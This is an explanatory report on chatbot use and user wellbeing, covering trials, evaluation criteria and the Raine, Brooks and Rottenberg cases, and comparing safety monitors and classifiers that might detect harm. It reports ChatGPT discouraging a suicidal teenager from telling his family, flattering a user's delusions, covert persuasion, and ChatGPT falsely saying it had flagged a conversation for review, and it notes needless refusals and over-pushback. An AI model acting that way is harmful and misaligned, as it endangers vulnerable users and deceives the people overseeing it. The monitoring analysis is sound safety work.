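To measure how ChatGPT users fare, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed 4,076 users of its voice mode in November 2024 (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Of these, 1,743 were exceptionally heavy users and the rest were selected at random. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up, so the results may not represent users who closed it.

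The researchers also ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, such as one that detects support-seeking. A few triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

The trial lasted 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed the 981 people who completed it, out of 2,539 recruited. Each person had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, non-personal or a free choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

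The table shows differences in final scores, adjusted for starting scores. The first column of results compares the engaging voice with text, and the second gives the regression coefficient for daily time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Engaging voice compared with text | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
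| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.20 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Voice did slightly better than text, although Fang and colleagues found that the advantage faded among people who used the chatbot longer. Personal topics left people a little lonelier than a free choice of topic (+0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). These differences are very small, and they come from models that adjust for time spent, which the assignment itself affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing only people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment, because someone who uses text for ten minutes may differ from someone who uses voice for ten minutes.

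#### Why the link with heavy use may not be causal

The trial is best known for finding that heavier users fared worse on all four measures (last column). But the researchers assigned only the voice and the topic and let participants choose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes.

If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week of a month-long study, he may talk to ChatGPT more because his evenings are empty. He may also be lonelier and see fewer people by the end of the month. The break-up would have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. Adjusting for his loneliness on the first day would not correct for this, because the break-up had not happened yet.

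People who socialised less at the start used the chatbot somewhat more, which suggests that people's social lives partly influence how much they use it. The association is also modest. Time spent with the chatbot had a correlation of −0.22 with change in socialising, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers have to control the amount of use.

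### What happens when people stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI use affects wellbeing by having people give it up. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had messaged ChatGPT from other devices.

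Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported more in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). The time they spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. There was no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing at either point.

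Most of these people had not been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their written answers, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. If those small exchanges explain the result, the harm came from ChatGPT replacing conversations with other people. A monitor or classifier would not detect this harm in the chats, because requests for a lasagne recipe contain nothing harmful, however many there are.

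The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may be inclined to report a benefit. The bonuses also differed, with the two-week group able to earn $80 and the one-day group $5.71. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had broken the rules at some point, which probably reduced the measured effect. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the users most attached to it.

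The effect of stopping was no larger for people who reported more daily use, which is not what we would expect if more daily use simply caused more loneliness. It was larger for people who had had their accounts longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. This fits the example of a woman who has gradually stopped asking her colleagues for help, even if she spends only twenty minutes a day on ChatGPT.

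Longer studies give weaker evidence about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later once the researchers accounted for later use. The second survey measured use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it isn't clear which came first. It also missed more than 60% of the original users.

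Other trials have found little or no effect on people's wellbeing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. Shorter trials mainly measure how people behave towards the AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, found that personalised models changed people's attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

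These results can all be true. Ten minutes of assigned conversation a day for a month doesn't necessarily replace any human contact, but an assistant that has handled every small question for two years may have replaced a good deal of it. Zhao and colleagues' trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary use can make people lonelier, but the effect was small and needs to be replicated with a comparison group that gives up something equally familiar.

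### Eight weeks of persuasion that barely added up

Repeated influence does not always add up to a large effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using their own chatbot with 3,160 people. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began arguing against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

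Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

This is partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no growth in persuasion over time.

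The effect may have faded between exposures. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, it was 0.099 SD, although Velez and colleagues made this comparison afterwards and warn against treating it as causal. If each exposure shifts a belief by a, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure, the total approaches

a / (1 − r)

If each exposure causes a shift of 0.1 SD and 10% of the accumulated shift remains by the next exposure, the total never exceeds about 0.11 SD, however many years the exposures continue. If 90% remains, the total approaches 1 SD. The total therefore depends on how often the exposures occur and how long their effects last.

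In the trial, people had on average two or three conversations on the subject in eight weeks, and the chatbot usually argued in passing against what they already thought. In a delusional spiral, the user raises the subject many times a day and the chatbot agrees, so the trial doesn't show that such spirals are harmless. It does show that a chatbot can argue one side for weeks while its users, on average, hardly change their minds. A detector could correctly flag the biased passages, but only measuring the people would reveal how little effect those passages had.

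The covert arguments were also bad for the chatbot's operator, because people in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. The maker of a sycophantic chatbot gets no such warning, because people like it.

### What makes a good wellbeing test

Trials with people take weeks, so developers also test how models behave in sample conversations. In 2026, Anthropic published its criteria for these tests in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* and announced $5 million in grants for independent research on AI and wellbeing.

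Researchers should define exactly what a test measures and cite evidence that this matters. The test should count both harmful replies and needless refusals, since a model that answers every sad message with a helpline number would otherwise score perfectly. It should include mild and severe cases, and often conversations in which the risk grows over several turns. Clinical or other experts should help design it. If an AI model does the scoring, researchers should compare its scores with those of human experts and consider using a different model from the one being tested.

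The guidance also warns against tests whose scores change with superficial rewording, and tests so easy that every leading model passes. It suggests at least 100 distinct cases for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. If a model passes 90% of 100 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so 100 cases can reveal a large difference between two models but not a small one. With 1,000 cases, the margin falls to about 2 points.

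These tests measure the model, so they are not wellbeing metrics despite their name. GPT-4o's April update would probably have failed a good one. But a model could pass every such test while its users stopped asking their colleagues for help. The two methods work best together, with a trial with people to establish that a behaviour hurts them and a test of the model to check each new version for it. Anthropic's demand for evidence behind each measure supports this approach, though the guidance accepts gaps in that evidence if researchers state them.

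### Where wellbeing metrics fall short

Surveys and trials are slow. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives, but the difference became significant only at the follow-up, four weeks after the start. A company could still run a month-long trial before a major release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would have had time for a trial before each update. A trial would not help a user who is already in crisis.

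Taking part is also voluntary. Someone who spends twelve hours a day with a chatbot may not want to fill in a form about it, and Phang and colleagues lost more than half of their recruits before the end of the month. If the people who fare worst are the most likely to leave, the results will make users look healthier than they are.

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 1 user in 100 lonelier by a full point on the four-point scale and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average rises by 0.01 points. Given how much people's scores varied in the OpenAI and MIT trial, a simple comparison would need about 93,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Adjusting for starting scores would lower that number, but it would still be many thousands. At a company with 800 million weekly users, that 1% would be 8 million people. Researchers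 can look separately at the heaviest users or at those who were already vulnerable, but they have to guess in advance where the harm is.

Even a trial that shows harm can't identify who was harmed. If loneliness rises by 0.1 SD in one group, nobody can tell which members would have been less lonely without the chatbot. A company could send every user a questionnaire and contact those with alarming scores, but this would pick out people in distress from any cause and miss those who did not reply or did not recognise their own distress.

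Between surveys, a company could estimate wellbeing from signs in people's conversations. Phang and colleagues compared survey answers with classified conversations for about 400 people and found that those who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey showed more affection towards it in their messages. The company would need to check these signs regularly against new surveys, because people may start to write differently or the chatbot may change.

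Finally, a wellbeing metric can become misleading if a company trains a model to improve it. Thumbs-up ratings from users were useful for finding bad replies, but they became misleading once OpenAI trained a model to earn them. Similarly, a chatbot trained to lower loneliness scores on a monthly survey might learn to be especially warm just before the survey, or to persuade people that they are less lonely than they are.

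The score can improve without any deception. Suppose 20 of an app's 100 users score 3.5 for loneliness and the other 80 score 2, for an average of 2.3. If an update drives away half of the lonely users, the average falls to about 2.2, although nobody is less lonely. A company can avoid this by continuing to survey people after they leave. It can also keep the answers out of training and let outside researchers choose the questions and the timing, so the chatbot's developers have less opportunity to aim for the score.

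## What each method shows in the published cases

Most harmful chats stay private, but parts of three people's conversations with ChatGPT are now public. Adam Raine's and Allan Brooks's appear in lawsuits against OpenAI, and Sophie Rottenberg's mother wrote about her daughter's in a newspaper essay. Moderation scores for Raine's messages and classifier results for ChatGPT's replies to Brooks are also public. Nobody has published results from a trajectory monitor, a conversation-arc classifier or a wellbeing survey for any of the three, so we can only infer from the reported chats how well those methods would have worked.

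### Adam Raine's flagged messages

Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was confiding in it about his mental health, and later about plans to end his life. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes in full the parents' allegation that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's chats in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) repeats these counts.

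| Score needed | Messages kept | Share of all flags | Per week in December | Per week in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 377 | 100% | 2–3 | more than 20 |
| Above 50% | 181 | 48% | about 1 | about 10 |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% | about 1 every seven weeks | about 1 |

The complaint gives weekly figures only for the first row. The other weekly figures are based on the assumption that the mix of high and low scores stayed the same throughout.

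A 90% confidence threshold discards most of the flags but leaves 23 messages flagged for self-harm. Any one of them could have alerted a reviewer, without a running total or a model that read the whole history. The parents allege that no safety system ended a conversation, notified them or required ChatGPT to redirect their son to human help.

It is less certain that these warnings existed while he was alive. The lawyers don't explain how they obtained the scores. They had them by 26 August 2025, when they filed the case, which was probably too early for OpenAI to have handed over internal records. They may have run OpenAI's moderation model, which is free for developers, on saved chats. If so, the counts show what the filter could detect, but not what OpenAI recorded at the time.

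A summary sheet from the family's side, *News Alert: Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), gives different figures from the complaint. In the sheet, the share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April, when Raine had 300 chats a day. The April figures would mean about 50 chats a day with self-harm language, far more than the 20 or so flagged messages a week in the complaint. The two sets of figures must count different things, so they can't be combined.

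#### When a weekly count would have stood out

Suppose a monitor treats 2.5 flags a week as normal for Raine, based on December, and sounds an alarm at eight. Measured against the usual random variation, eight is well above normal:

(8 − 2.5) / √2.5 ≈ 3.5

If flags arrived independently at the December rate, a week with eight or more would happen about once in four and a half years.

The complaint gives only the beginning and end of the rise. If the count grew by the same amount each week, it reached eight around 10 January. If it doubled every six weeks, it reached eight around 10 February. The alarm would therefore have sounded two to three months before Raine died.

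These dates are rough. The two growth patterns produce only about 210 and 150 flags between December and April, so some weeks must have had many more flags than either pattern predicts. If most of the extra flags came in a late surge, the alarm would have sounded later.

Much of the rise may also reflect heavier use. According to the amended complaint, Raine's daily time on ChatGPT rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours by March. Flags rose about eightfold and hours about fourfold, so flags per hour may only have doubled. Dividing flags by use, to avoid false alarms about heavy users, would have hidden part of the warning, because in this case the heavier use was itself a warning sign.

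#### What the filter missed

On his last night, Raine sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations. According to the complaint, the photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk. It may not have looked dangerous by itself, but anyone who had read the previous months of chats would have understood it. This is a structural failure of per-message moderation, which scores each message without considering the earlier ones.

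A conversation-arc classifier would probably have given a severe rating well before then. Raine wrote that he wanted someone to find out about his plan and stop him. ChatGPT urged him to keep it from his family and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." That reply could seem warm on its own, but a classifier given both messages would have detected that the chatbot was discouraging a teenager from getting help.

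The family also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Raine's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", facts that a text filter normally lacks. A wellbeing survey might have added little, because it would have relied on him to answer honestly, and a monthly one could have come too late.

The chatbot's own safeguards also scored differently depending on how OpenAI tested them. The amended complaint cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o, the model Raine used, correctly handled 100% of single prompts requesting self-harm instructions but only 73.5% of multi-turn conversations. The two tests may have differed in more than length, but a developer who ran only the single-prompt test would have found no problem.

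The family's lawyers also blame a change in OpenAI's rules. Until May 2024, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The new rules required it to encourage people in distress to seek support, but did not allow it to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers read the old rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower, so it may not have required ChatGPT to turn away someone who only described suicidal feelings.

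#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), its lawyers wrote in a court filing of 25 November that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and about cries for help that people around him had ignored.

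The 377 flags and the 100 referrals can both be accurate. A referral inside a chat relies on the user to act, and the family's complaint is that nothing happened outside the chat. The referral count also doesn't cover ChatGPT's other replies, and a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and discourage the user from telling his family in another.

OpenAI also disputes that this was cooperative use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argue that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI's claim in the filing that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm, and notes that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way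 it was programmed to act".

If Raine disguised some requests, those exchanges were closer to jailbreaks than to cooperative use. But someone who consistently hid his intentions would be unlikely to write 23 messages that scored above 90%. A desperate teenager can also break the terms of use without attacking the system, simply by asking a direct question.

OpenAI's account and the family's both come from parties to the lawsuit. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted parts of the chats without necessary context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and a December update noted that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. A complete set of dated scores would show when the warnings began far better than the totals do.

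### Allan Brooks and the replies that agreed with him

Brooks founded a recruiting business in Ontario and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. His account of what happened next comes mainly from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. He then said that existing mathematics seemed like a "2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

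Over the following days, ChatGPT named his ideas "chronoarithmics" and told him they might break the encryption that protects global payments. It encouraged him to warn the authorities and helped him write to them. He contacted the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, among others. When few people answered, ChatGPT told him at least one security agency was probably watching him.

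Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of over 14 hours a day. He forgot to eat, his work suffered and he withdrew from his family. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Just before 3 a.m. on 13 May, it told him that he was not hallucinating and that it was not role-playing.

#### The classifiers that Adler ran

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, ran classifiers on more than a million words of these chats with Brooks's permission. OpenAI had developed the classifiers in its research with MIT and released them publicly. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that they classified more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

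A classifier can therefore detect a delusional spiral from individual messages if it has suitable categories. OpenAI's standard moderation categories would probably have flagged little, because a reply that calls a theory of numbers revolutionary is neither hateful nor violent. This is an inference, because nobody has published standard moderation scores for these chats.

These results would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats. Suppose they find unwavering agreement in 40% of ordinary replies, because people often ask for things that a chatbot has no reason to dispute. A reply in a chat like Brooks's would then be only about twice as likely to be flagged as an ordinary reply. Over 20 replies, though, we would expect about 17 flags in his chat and 8 in an ordinary one. If the flags were independent, only about one in 20,000 stretches of 20 ordinary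 replies would reach 17.

Flags tend to come in runs, so the real figure would be less impressive, but a count would still work much better than a single flag. A trajectory monitor would then need only a suitable classifier and a count of its flags, not new technology.

Brooks's own questions were another signal. Asking once whether an idea is crazy is sensible, but Brooks asked fifty times in four weeks. A monitor could count such questions even without a classifier for sycophancy, though it would still have to distinguish them from those of a student who repeatedly asks whether her answers are right.

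#### The whole conversation and a fresh opinion

On 19 May, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was in "some sort of mania". ChatGPT replied that he had been absorbed in the project for days and was "barely sleeping", but that he was neither manic nor delusional. That exchange alone would have given a conversation-arc classifier strong evidence. The classifier would probably have given a severe rating for reality distortion potential on the scale that Sharma and colleagues used for Claude.

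Reading all the chats would have been harder because a million words is roughly 1.3 million tokens, more than many models can process at once. The classifier would have needed to work through the chats in parts or use summaries. A summary written by a model that treated the theory as correct might describe Brooks as a mathematician making steady progress.

The spiral broke when Brooks described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which had much less context and put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini had not spent weeks agreeing with him, so it had no earlier replies pushing it to agree again. This suggests a simple check in which a second model assesses the user's current claim without reading the conversation that produced it, though one answer doesn't show that Gemini is generally more reliable. The model that judges the claim may do better without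 the history, but the detector needs it to recognise a pattern.

A wellbeing metric might have detected the harm to Brooks if it had measured sleep, meals and time with family instead of satisfaction. But the episode lasted about three weeks, so it could have begun and ended between two monthly surveys. His brother noticed the change but had no way to alert OpenAI.

#### The report that ChatGPT pretended to send

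After Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later told him that it had submitted several critical flags for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. ChatGPT also had no way to check whether automatic systems had flagged the chat, so its answers aren't evidence either way.

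Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm he had suffered. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, he received a general message about AI mistakes, and a third attempt went no better. His reports described the harm more clearly than any classifier could, but he had no sign that they had reached anyone able to act on them.

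Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler's view that OpenAI's classifier signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. Landymore points out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using the classifiers, so its systems may never have produced a warning about Brooks for anyone to ignore.

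### Sophie Rottenberg and what she hid from her therapist

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her family found her ChatGPT conversations months later, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described them in a New York Times essay that August. Rottenberg had confided in a persona called Harry, which acted as her therapist. She told it about her suicidal thoughts and then about a plan, but hid these thoughts from her human therapist. About two months before she died, she told her parents that she was suicidal.

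Harry urged her to seek help and suggested ways to cope, whereas the chatbot in Brooks's case simply agreed with Brooks. Harry also helped her revise the note she left for her parents. Classifiers for sycophancy or delusion would probably have found little in most of these replies.

An ordinary self-harm filter would have been more useful. A statement of a plan fits the self-harm/intent category in OpenAI's moderation model exactly, so the filter would probably have flagged Rottenberg, although nobody has published scores for her messages. A running total would have added little, because one clear statement of a plan is enough reason to act.

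A conversation-arc classifier could also have connected her plan with the fact that her therapist didn't know about it, since both were in the chats. If they appeared in different messages, a filter that scored each message separately might have flagged the plan but had no reason to flag the other message. Together they mean that advice to talk to a professional was not working, because she already had a therapist and was not telling them the truth.

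Wellbeing metrics would probably have been the least effective method, because they rely on surveys, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from her therapist may also hide them in a questionnaire. In other settings, researchers use surveys to find out what chat logs leave out, but in this case the chat log contained what she would not tell a professional in person. Some people may confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody to follow up, and they might stop if that changed.

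### Missing labels and missing totals

In all three cases, the chats contained clear signs of danger. If the alleged scores existed at the time, Raine's case is one in which a filter flagged the harm and no one acted on it. In Brooks's case, the main problem was that the standard filter lacked a relevant category, though OpenAI researchers had already built one that would have worked. Rottenberg's plan fell within an existing category, so her case probably resembles Raine's.

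This weakens the claim that systems that read one message at a time can't detect harms from ordinary use. A company could have detected much of the danger by adding a few categories, keeping a weekly count and setting up some response to both. These changes take less work than designing a new kind of monitor.

Some of what message filters miss is still due to their design. No threshold would have caught a photograph that scored 0%, and a single flattering reply is weak evidence unless the system also counts the earlier ones. Rottenberg's concealment mattered only in combination with her plan. Counting replies is a simple form of trajectory monitoring, so a filter that does it is no longer moderating purely message by message.

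The way cases become public also favours methods that read text. Lawyers and journalists build their accounts from chat logs, so a case is most likely to become public when its logs contain something shocking. If a pupil stops learning algebra, or a man gradually stops phoning his friends, the logs may contain nothing shocking, and the case is unlikely to be reported. There is no reason to think that every harm from ordinary use produces logs like Raine's, so the published cases don't show that text detectors are nearly sufficient.

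### The wider case series

The three cases belong to a larger group. In the New York Times investigation that covered the GPT-4o update, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The group also includes the 38 patients in Danish psychiatric records whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Nolan mentions another estimate that at least 17 people fell into delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations.

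Moore and colleagues, whose study of 19 people's logs is the most detailed, note that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. The allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of such cases into a single proceeding and that lawyers plan to file more.

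These numbers can't be added together, because the same person may appear in several of them. They also don't measure how common the harm is, because journalists find people who come forward or whose families do, and a psychiatrist's notes mention a chatbot only if it comes up.

The Danish records are still useful because they start from patients rather than transcripts. They can include someone whose chats nobody has read or whose messages looked harmless, which makes them closer to a wellbeing metric than the other collections. If researchers could, with consent, compare such patients' chats with their medical records, they could find out which harms don't show up in the text.

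Most published accounts don't include classifier scores, but one describes a safeguard that reacted late. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that he had found a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed it. On 25 April 2025, the day police shot and killed him, he told ChatGPT that he planned violence. According to Nolan, its first replies appeared to encourage him before its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help.

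The filters responded to an explicit threat, which their categories cover. The belief behind the threat had developed in earlier conversations, and a detector for delusions might have flagged it then. It is impossible to tell whether that would have changed the outcome, since Taylor was seriously ill and people around him already knew it.

### The four methods side by side

In the table, "alleged" means the evidence comes from a lawsuit, "documented" means someone ran the method and reported the result, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement based on the published chats.

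| Method | Adam Raine | Allan Brooks | Sophie Rottenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-message moderation | Alleged: 377 flags for self-harm, 23 of them above 90%, but 0% for the last photograph | Documented: research classifiers flagged over 85% of replies for agreement and over 90% for affirming his uniqueness. Inferred: standard categories would have flagged little | Inferred: would have flagged her stated plan |
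| Trajectory monitor | Inferred from the alleged counts: alarm roughly two to three months before his death | Inferred: early alarm from repeated agreement or from his 50 reality checks | Inferred: little benefit once she had stated a plan |
| Conversation-arc classifier | Inferred: severe rating, partly because ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family | Inferred: severe rating by 19 May at the latest, if it could process chats of that length | Inferred: could have connected her plan with the fact that her therapist didn't know |
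| Wellbeing metric | Inferred: sharp rise in hours of use, but survey answers uncertain | Inferred: lost sleep, missed meals and isolation, if a survey came in time | Inferred: likely to miss her, because she hid her thoughts from a professional |

The table makes detection look easier than it is, because all three people came to public attention after something had gone badly wrong. Researchers who start from a known death or breakdown can nearly always find warning signs in the months before it. Such cases don't show how often the same signs appear in people who come to no harm.

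An alarm that goes off at eight flagged messages in a week would have identified Raine. It might also go off every week for a crisis-line volunteer who talks through her shifts with ChatGPT, or for a novelist whose main character is suicidal. Their counts won't be made public in a lawsuit, as Raine's were, so the published cases can't show how often this would happen.

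## What happens after a warning: false alarms, privacy and intervention

How rare the harm is and how good the detector is both affect the number of false alarms, such as the one about the crisis-line volunteer. Having more false alarms limits what a company can do about each alarm. For example, a company can show a helpline number to a million people a day, but it can't send someone to check on them all.

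### When the harm is rare

Suppose a detector looks for conversations that could severely distort a user's view of reality, which made up 0.076% of conversations with Claude. It catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

(0.00076 × 0.95) / (0.00076 × 0.95 + 0.99924 × 0.01) ≈ 7%

At 100 million conversations a day, that means about 72,000 correct alarms and a million false ones.

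Better recall would hardly help, since only 7% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every case. To make half its alarms correct, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 1,400 harmless conversations. Anthropic's newer jailbreak defence refuses only about 1 harmless query in 2,000, so such rates are possible. But a request for help with chemical weapons is easier to define than a conversation that feeds a delusion.

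The usual remedy is a second check, which can be slower and more expensive than the first because it covers only the flagged conversations. The table shows the daily results if this check keeps 90% of the correct alarms, in two cases. In the first, it also keeps 5% of the false alarms. In the second, it keeps 30% of them because it makes many of the same mistakes as the first detector.

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Cases missed |
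|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 72,200 | 999,000 | 7% | 3,800 |
| Second check keeps 5% of false alarms | 65,000 | 50,000 | 57% | 11,000 |
| Second check keeps 30% of false alarms | 65,000 | 300,000 | 18% | 11,000 |

A second check helps most when it uses information the first one lacked, such as a novelist's earlier request for help with a thriller.

A developer can also focus on topics where harm is common. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. If a detector for that broader problem had the same error rates, 89% of its warnings on those topics would be correct. In practice it would probably make more mistakes, because a harmless conversation about a painful marriage resembles a harmful one more than a request for code does.

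Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on the response to a warning. At that level, about 14 conversations get the response needlessly for each one that needs it. This is acceptable for a helpline number that the user can ignore, but not for a visit from the police.

### Responses inside the chat

#### A more careful reply

The mildest response is for the chatbot to choose its words more carefully. OpenAI's safety summaries prompt ChatGPT to do this when earlier chats contained warning signs. Anthropic relies on training and on standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation. A false alarm does little harm, usually no more than a stilted answer.

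When Anthropic had its models continue real conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, the older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, far less often than Opus 4.5. OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. These tests assessed the models' replies and didn't follow any users, so they don't show whether people fared better.

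More caution can also annoy people. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found that this sometimes felt excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks is probably why that model corrected itself less often in conversations where an earlier Claude model may have been sycophantic.

A careful reply can help when a helpline number would be irrelevant. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. In August 2025, ChatGPT might have gone along with this, but OpenAI was working on an update that would make it explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

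#### A crisis banner

Claude.ai shows a banner with sources of human help when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which has a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries. Including fiction will show the banner to many novelists who don't need it, but also to people who describe their own feelings through a character.

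Anthropic has published scores for Claude's replies, but its account of the banner doesn't include the number of people who used it to contact a helpline. Referrals can fail even when they reach the right person, as happened in Raine's case.

#### A reminder to take a break

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. A timer can trigger the reminder, so OpenAI doesn't need to read the messages. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers proposed the idea after OpenAI published a study with MIT in March 2025. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the proposal until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

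The colleagues had a point, because the study couldn't show that long use caused harm. But OpenAI could have tested the reminder by showing it to a random half of heavy users and comparing the two halves' hours of use and sleep. Allan Brooks, who averaged more than 14 hours a day, would have seen about four reminders a day on a three-hour schedule. Those reminders probably wouldn't have outweighed the chatbot's claims that he was about to break the world's encryption.

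#### A different model

OpenAI also has a router, software that chooses which model answers a message. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes using the router for sensitive conversations. When the router detects signs of acute distress, it can pass the chat to a model that should respond better.

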